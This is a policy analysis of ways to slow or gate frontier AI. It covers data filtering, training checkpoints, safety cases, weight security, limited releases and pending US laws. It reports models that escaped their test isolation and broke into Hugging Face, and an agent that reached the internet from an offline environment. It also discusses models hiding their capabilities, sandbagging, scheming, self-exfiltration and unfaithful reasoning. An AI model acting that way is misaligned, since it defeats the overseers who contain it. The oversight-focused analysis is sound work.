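A developer can also go ahead with the training run but first remove documents on certain topics, such as making pathogens more dangerous, from the pre-training data. After the run, the developer can still train the model to refuse questions about the material or try to erase it from the model, but getting a model that never learned the material requires training a new one.

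In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which an automatic filter had removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter searched for suspicious terms, then passed doubtful documents to a small classifier model. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The models trained on filtered data did far worse on questions about dangerous biology but showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

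The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on biothreat-related text. This resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than that of models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training.

By the formula above, running 300 million tokens through a model of this size takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or around nine hours on a single H100, so the computation would hardly deter anyone. Collecting the text is probably the bigger obstacle, since 300 million tokens is equivalent to a couple of thousand books on a specialised subject. A state laboratory could collect that much, but an isolated amateur would struggle.

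Someone can also supply the missing information when the model is used. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous material placed in its prompt, for instance by a search tool. Filtering had removed the facts but not the model's ability to reason about them. It therefore protects less when the information is easy to find with a search engine.

Rathi and Radford continued this work in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' abilities in related subjects. Filtering also worked better on larger models. In the largest, it set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. This is encouraging because larger models might have inferred the missing knowledge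 from the remaining data. However, all the models were small compared with frontier models, and the trend may not continue at that scale.

Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A model can be a good programmer without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily, but the knowledge needed to fix a software flaw is largely the knowledge needed to exploit it. As with licensing, the decision must be made before training, so the developer can only filter out dangers that someone has already thought of. A wrong choice does much less harm than it would in licensing, because society still gets the model.

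### Keeping methods private

For training methods, publication matters more than the end of a training run. A company that has finished a model can still slow its rivals by keeping its method secret, but it permanently loses that advantage when it publishes. DeepSeek described R1's reinforcement learning in January 2025, and within days a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a simple number game, for about $30. That is far from reproducing R1, but it shows how little another group needs to start experimenting.

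A government could go beyond secrecy and ban some research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of operations in a training run, track chips to verify the limit, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban protects the limit, since a method that needs a hundred times less computation would let a secret project stay below any limit that inspectors could enforce. The ban would also be the hardest part to define, because a faster way of training a medical model may work for any model. Barnett and colleagues think the ban would take significant effort to write and enforce, and they list surveillance of researchers' computers among the possible tools.

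### What a halt would need, before and after

Barnett and colleagues divide the powers needed for a halt into restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference (running a finished model). Which of these a government needs depends on whether a dangerous model already exists.

| | Before a dangerous model exists | After one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Cap large runs, using tracked chips and monitored data centres | The same, but only to prevent further models |
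| Post-training | Less urgent | May need limits, to stop people making existing models more dangerous |
| Running models | People keep using existing models | May need monitoring or restriction |
| Weights | Prevent dangerous models by preventing their training | Guard every copy and restrict release |
| Home computers | Exempt | Exempt unless dangerous models have spread or need little computing power |

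One of the plans they examine stops chip production instead. Rival states could easily confirm that the most advanced factories had closed, and nobody would need to inspect how existing chips were being used. They think the halt might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research, but this depends on how soon governments adopt it, because the plan leaves existing chips in use and each month of production adds more.

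They call another plan the "Last-minute Wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. Governments would have to deal with the emergency before building monitoring they could have built earlier. They might also have to control small clusters and even home computers, which an earlier training cap could have exempted. Barnett and colleagues list limits on consumer computers among the measures that don't yet have even a working prototype.

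## Checkpoints during training

A developer that pauses a training run can test the partly trained model and use the results to decide whether and how to continue. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause development if the right safeguards weren't in place.

A gated checkpoint is a planned stop during training at which the model has to pass set tests before work may continue. (Engineers also call a saved copy of a model's weights a "checkpoint".) A gated checkpoint can't undo earlier training, but the developer can still decide not to build the full model.

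### From the stop to the restart

The developer should decide before the run starts what will trigger a stop, because later it will be tempted to delay. The trigger may be an amount of computation, a date, or an event such as a model getting out of its test environment. When the trigger is reached, engineers save a copy of the weights and halt the run.

Testers then measure the saved copy's dangerous capabilities, such as how well it can break into computers, and look for bad behaviour, such as cheating on tasks. They also need to check the systems that contain the model, preferably before running these tests, because testing for a dangerous capability can cause harm if the model has it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced so that it could see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*,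 the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company.

Someone then has to judge the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The developer can present its evidence to the judges as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose, and notes that the method comes from safety-critical industries. A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. Engineers would support each claim with test results,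 and if either claim were false, the argument would fail.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as deployment. A safety case is harder to make during development than for a release, where the model is finished. At a checkpoint, the developer has to show that a model it hasn't built yet will still be safe when it reaches the next checkpoint.

The response to a failure depends on its cause. Engineers can repair a leaky test environment and repeat the test. If the training rewarded cheating, they can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, fix the tasks and train again. A dangerous capability may call for more protection even if the company never plans to release the model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models above its "High" threshold, and during development too for models above "Critical". If no remedy works, the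 developer has to abandon the run.

### How far apart the tests can be

A developer can also test a saved copy while the run continues. This saves time, but the results are for a model that the developer has already improved on.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, a measure that counts computation double when the method is twice as efficient. If the developer knew the threshold, it could stop at 99. Since it doesn't, its testers look for a warning sign that appears earlier in training.

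If the developer tests the model at every fourfold increase and pauses the run until the results arrive, it has to set the alarm at 25 units. A model at 24 would pass, and the next test would come at 96, just in time. With the alarm at 30, a model at 29 could pass and reach 116 before the next test.

Now suppose that testing takes six weeks, training continues, and effective compute doubles every month. The model then grows by a further factor of about 2.8 before anyone has the results, so the alarm has to be much lower:

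alarm = 100 ÷ (4 × 2^1.5) ≈ 9

The table applies the same assumptions to other spacings. It also shows how long the run would be stopped in total between 1 unit and 100. Without stops, going from 1 unit to 100 would take about six and a half months.

| Increase between tests | Alarm if the run stops for each test | Alarm if training continues | Total time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 17 | 6 | 3 months (2 stops) |
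| Fourfold | 25 | 9 | 4.5 months (3 stops) |
| Twofold | 50 | 18 | 9 months (6 stops) |

Stopping at every twofold increase in compute would more than double the length of the run, so developers have a reason to keep training and set a lower alarm threshold instead. But early in training, there may be no sign of the ability for testers to detect. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If a hacking ability emerged in the same way between 20 and 100 units of compute, testers would find no sign of it at 9 units but might find early signs at 25. The best argument for halting the run is therefore that it lets testers run their tests later, when more of the ability may have emerged.

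The companies' first safety frameworks set different intervals between tests. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test at every twofold increase in effective compute and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. The assessment rated OpenAI's plan above the others, if the company could stick to it, because the risk might change over a threefold increase or less.

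OpenAI's newer rules also use dates and events. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the May 2026 framework, the company reassesses at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. If effective compute doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold in six months, so six-monthly reviews alone would be far too slow. The second rule is more useful, but it relies on someone noticing that the model has changed.

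According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies cover when to run tests and under what conditions to halt development, though the details differ by company. Whether companies keep these promises when stopping is expensive is a separate question.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some work in August because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also wanted to use smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked before going ahead with its largest planned run.

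OpenAI also set up a quicker kind of stop. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers.

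Detecting a problem and deciding to stop takes about an hour in total. This is very quick if the danger grows over weeks of training, but it may be too slow to stop a model from copying its weights to an outside computer.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the public internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped that run and, several days later, paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further gaps by attacking its own system. The pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government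 sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI used its safety case properly here. When an assumption it had written down proved false, it stopped the work that depended on it. But both pauses were reactions to models that had already got out, not planned checkpoints. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice and start it again, but they don't show that its tests would have found the problem before the models got out.

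OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, is closer to a real gate because it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes rigorous safety arguments harder to construct for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

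*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI's procedure for approving and pausing training runs. The written case for a run covers how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the environment contains it and how monitors watch it. Another employee looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that invalidates the case.

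By November there were also gates between the later stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline, that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second limit because it removes the half hour in which people decide. But it only applies when a model reaches the internet, and someone still has to order a halt in other cases.

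### Who should judge

A weakness of the September guidelines is that everyone who can veto a run works for the company that wants the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the July break-in. The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A leader's veto would help in such a case only if one of the leaders took the warning seriously.

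The dissent report needs an author who isn't worried about keeping their job. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety-case programme. The three say the way the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, but fear among the remaining staff would damage the procedure whoever was right about the dismissals.

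In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each frontier company accept embedded evaluators from an independent organisation such as METR, with much the same access as employees. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

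Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and in October it gave six METR staff such access. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. An embedded evaluator could reveal that a company had skipped a test or ignored a failed one. But in the role Amodei describes, evaluators verify and report, so the company would still decide whether to stop a run unless a government took over that decision.

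### Limits on speed

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Amodei wants to slow training rather than halt it because he thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

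A speed limit would make checkpoints easier to run. If effective compute doubled every three months instead of every month, a model would grow by a factor of only 1.4 during a six-week test. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase could then set the alarm at 18 instead of 9 without pausing training.

Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he believes developers can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The disagreement affects what a checkpoint is for. If safe development mainly requires care, a failed test means more work and a later restart, but if nobody knows how to build AI safely, developers need to be ready for a test they can't pass.

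OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the AI companies to agree on these limits, with safeguards required before each step up. That would amount to a series of shared checkpoints triggered by capability instead of computation. The companies would need a common way to measure capability, and each would want proof that the others had stopped at the same point.

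### Four ways to slow the frontier

The most detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four options for the US government, all of which rely on outside auditors or similar checks inside the companies.

| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Staff can still find more efficient ways to run models |
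| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the results published | It saves most time at the earlier, less dangerous stages |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least 9 months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company stays below a set risk, such as 1% a month, of existential catastrophe | It depends on the assessors' judgement, and a government could abuse it |

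The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, then use only one of the two intermediate options as it works towards the limit on risk. It thinks the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation.

The second option spares auditors from having to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. They would check that the company had published the work, because a company gains little from paying for a discovery that its competitors get free. This option leaves 5% of computing power for making models more capable, and the group assumes that the safety research would help with this about as much as another 5% would. Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data, because otherwise they could get training material by serving customers.

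Under the third option, the public would use each new model for months before the model could help build its successor. This would reverse the usual order, in which a company's own staff get the model first. It would also delay when a model could first sabotage AI research. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow progress very little.

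Only the fourth option requires a safety case. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk a company was going to run over the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. The 1% figure comes from an example with three companies. If each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the total would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

In its example, the group assumes that the risk of AI permanently taking control would be 75% at full speed, and that 40% is about as low as the United States could get it alone while staying ahead of China. The group calls the 1% threshold "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against millions of flights, but there is no record of AI takeovers that would help anyone distinguish a monthly risk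 of 0.5% from one of 2%, so a company close to the limit could dispute the number indefinitely. The shares in the second option measure danger less directly, but auditors could determine whether a company had complied.

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strict pacing now, but all want to try a moderate version immediately. One reason is that if governments wait until everyone agrees AI has reached the milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

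### What a checkpoint can miss

A model can gain a capability after it has passed a checkpoint's tests, through better prompts, new tools or further training. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that no team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything that the internet will, so a company has to allow for this when it sets its thresholds. The spacing calculation can include a margin for these later gains. If they could increase effective compute up to threefold, an alarm at 25 units has to come down to about 8. This creates the same problem as before, because at 8 units there may be little to find. It is better to give testers the best tools available, which allows a smaller margin, and to test again whenever the model or its tools change. This works while the developer still controls the weights.

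Passing is also weak evidence if the model knows it is taking a test. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) is about systems that hide their true capabilities and objectives while pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the task, which should bring out a skill it is concealing. Automated auditors could also search a company's research for signs that it had trained a model to do badly.

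Extra training works fairly well against hidden skills but not against hidden intentions, because a model that can behave well may do so only when someone is watching. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and adjust to them. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Judges should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one, and rely on safeguards that work whether or not the model is honest, such as a sealed environment. The September incident showed that such an environment can leak, which is a reason to test it more often than the model.

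Companies' biggest worry about checkpoints is that rivals will keep training while they stop. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic didn't join it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. A two-week pause takes little time, but three six-week stops would take just over four months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, so three such stops would use up the whole lead if the lower estimate is right.

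The group replies that the lead would last longer than this suggests, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That estimate depends on how much Chinese developers could do without American models to learn from. The group also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state. It argues that if China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, the United States gains very little by racing ahead, and that slowing down to give the companies time to improve their security could even leave them with a larger lead.

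A common rule would remove most of the disadvantage among American companies, since each would have to stop at the same point. The companies may not be able to agree on such a rule by themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need the government's support. In September, a day or so after OpenAI paused its training for the second time, Condon reported President Trump's view that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

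## Controls on a finished model that has not been released

Once training has produced a capability, the developer still controls who can use it. Until the developer releases the model or someone steals it, the developer holds every copy. It can delete the model, keep it in secure storage, let some of its staff use it, or offer it to selected customers.

Deleting a model and locking it away carry different risks. Suppose a company keeps a dangerous model on a disconnected server, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals it. Over five years, the chance of a theft is:

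1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Deleting every copy removes that risk, although outsiders can't confirm the deletion. The company loses the chance to study the model, but it could train an equivalent later for less. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, training an equivalent two years later would take about a ninth of the computation. The 5% figure is invented, but any risk that recurs every year is a reason not to store a model nobody plans to use.

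Most companies will want to use a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the controls at this stage mostly concern how well the company guards the weights, who may use the model, and whether anyone else has to agree.

### Guarding the weights

Security has to be in place earlier than the other controls, because a thief needs only one copy of the model and the owner can't get it back. Developers also save copies throughout a training run, so there is a copy worth stealing weeks before the model is finished. If a company starts improving its security only when tests reveal a dangerous capability, an intruder may already be inside its network.

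In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mostly states |
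| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

RAND's researchers counted 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They advised companies to keep all copies on a few closely watched systems and give fewer people access. They expected the fifth security level to take years to reach and to require help from governments' security services. A company can't fit years of work between a worrying test result and a theft, so it has to start long before it trains the model that needs protection.

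One defence takes advantage of the size of the file. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. With a limit of ten megabits per second, the 21 minutes needed to copy a file like Kimi K3's would become:

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

Two weeks is enough time for a security team to notice a transfer, find a manager and cut the connection. The limit on outgoing data does not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive, and it is harder to apply once the model serves customers, because its answers have to leave the same machines. Anthropic said that its protections that year were not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

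The US government has begun to offer some of the help that RAND thought companies would need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. But VandeHei (2026) notes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies still handle their own security, and that intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work.

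### Danger before release

A rule that takes effect at public release is enough only if nothing irreversible happens earlier. The evaluator METR disputed that assumption in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), arguing that AI agents working inside a company could sabotage further AI research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen even during training, and a test just before release would come too late to catch any of it.

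METR compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens and to developers of nuclear technology. Governments require both groups to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. METR also objected that a company building models in secret exposes the public to a risk they don't know about and haven't accepted.

In early 2025 this argument relied mostly on what future models might do. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made it much stronger by showing that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. The attack is weaker evidence for METR's other worries, since breaking into a website is very different from sabotaging a research programme or recruiting supporters.

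If staff couldn't use new models, customers would be the ones to find the faults that tests miss. Employees often find such faults, as they did with OpenAI's long-horizon model, and a developer can watch a few thousand employees' accounts far more closely than those of millions of customers. Putting conditions on internal use makes more sense than banning it. For example, a regulator could require tests before staff get access, complete logs of what the model does, and a separate review before the model helps to train its successor.

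Support for such rules grew after July. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They also wanted mandatory, independent audits.

Even a test before internal deployment would not have prevented the July attack, because it happened while the agents were being tested. The developer has to contain a model before first running it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to a pending bill for this reason.

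### Knowledge that outlasts the model

A model can also produce knowledge that remains after the developer deletes the model. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

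Even if both models were locked up, the researchers would still know what they had learned. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third probably could too, and it now knows there are weaknesses to find. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and kept their methods and the exact timing secret. These steps may delay rediscovery but can't rule it out.

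Testing an unreleased model can itself produce dangerous knowledge. When testers want to know whether a model can break into a computer, they can build a practice target and wipe it afterwards. But if they ask it to find a new weakness in cryptography that people use, the model can pass only by finding one, which leaves the developer with knowledge of a real weakness as well as a test result.

The developer can sometimes publish such a result safely. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them warned cryptographers without giving criminals a working tool. The later findings concern cryptography that people depend on now.

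The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies were to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed this. VandeHei separately reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

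In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to doubt that a pause would keep the knowledge from China indefinitely. But a pause could still achieve the more modest aim of leaving less for a Chinese intruder to steal.

The case for a pause also depends on which cryptography the researchers study. Defenders already know they need to replace the older methods, so finding another weakness in them would mainly be a reason to hurry. But much of the world is about to adopt the post-quantum standards, and a flaw in those would be far easier to fix now than in five years. A request to pause both kinds of research equally would sacrifice some of the most useful work.

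Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. That will protect messages they send afterwards, but not encrypted messages that someone recorded before either company had its results and kept in the hope of reading them later.

### Selected users first

A developer can let a limited group use a model instead of keeping it secret or releasing it generally. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

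Giving partners early access to an unreleased model so they can find and repair software flaws works only while attackers don't have a comparable model. Partners that join late may not finish their repairs in time. Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Partners therefore have to find flaws early and get repairs to users quickly.

Adding partners protects more systems, but it also means the developer has to trust more people. If each partner had a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten partners and 39% with fifty. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. A leaked login is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account.

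OpenAI instead planned to limit access to only part of a model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would release Astra broadly but reserve its most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers at first. Ordinary customers could then use the rest of the model without waiting. This plan depends on safeguards to keep those customers from using the reserved abilities, whereas under Project Glasswing most people couldn't use the model at all.

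### A voluntary review

Until 2026, the US government mostly left the decision to release a model to its developer. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let officials test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the tests.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that Mythos changed the debate, especially within the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government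 access to frontier models*).

The review is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the review covers, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find every risk. A company's own staff can also still use the model during the 30-day window.

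Officials had until 1 August to write the procedure, but they influenced a major release before then. On 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, after sharing their names with the government. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

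The think tank doubts that OpenAI had much choice. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI had surely noticed. The clause in the executive order covers only what that section of the order authorises, so officials can still apply this kind of pressure using powers they have under other laws.

The twelve-day delay gave officials more time to test GPT-5.6 before everyone could use it. It helped defenders much less. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, and twelve days is at most a tenth of that lag.

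VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or say what was wrong with them. If he is right, the United States already has something close to an approval system, regardless of the order's wording.

VandeHei approves of this, and there is a case for it. Officials can act within days on classified information, without waiting for Congress, so an informal review can meet a deadline that new legislation would miss. But it works only while this administration cares about the risk and companies are willing to cooperate. A company whose model is rejected in secret can't compare its treatment with a competitor's, and outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected the model for safety or as a favour to someone.

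In August, a group of senators urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework based in law (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They argued that clear standards would preserve companies' incentives to build American models while letting the government act quickly against genuine risks.

### Which steps the laws cover

By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The details of the FRONTIER Act below come from its July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The table also includes SB 53, a California law passed in 2025.

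| Measure | What it covers before release | When the government can stop a model | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Company policies on weight security and internal use; reports of serious risks and incidents | During development, internal use or deployment, but only in an emergency | Private organisations with a federal licence, for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Review for approval | At release | Independent verification organisations |
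| SAFE AI Act | Tests before staff use; possible limits on the speed of development | At release, and in an emergency | Government evaluators inside the company |
| California's SB 53 | Company policies on weight security and internal use | No general power | Mainly the developer |

MONITOR has the clearest approval requirement, but it applies late. Refusing approval would keep the public from using a model, but would not prevent its theft or undo discoveries staff had already made with it. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, and would also let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

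The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. No other federal official could have restricted a frontier model on the same grounds. This version would have replaced much of the informal system VandeHei describes with one that companies could challenge in court.

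The private examiners would have had 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary once they judged the risk imminent. This may be quick enough if staff are misusing a model over several weeks, but a model or thief already copying the weights will finish long before the 72 hours are up.

California's SB 53 and two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, rely mainly on disclosure. They fit a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules are converging on the principle that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Disclosure can start before release. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use, but a regulator who dislikes the explanation can't forbid the model on that basis.

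How early a company must report an incident also depends on how the law defines one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, although they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. In California, a company that discovers a theft of its weights doesn't have to report it as a critical incident until someone is hurt. An earlier report would give other companies and the government time to prepare. FRONTIER's July version would have counted the theft itself as an incident.

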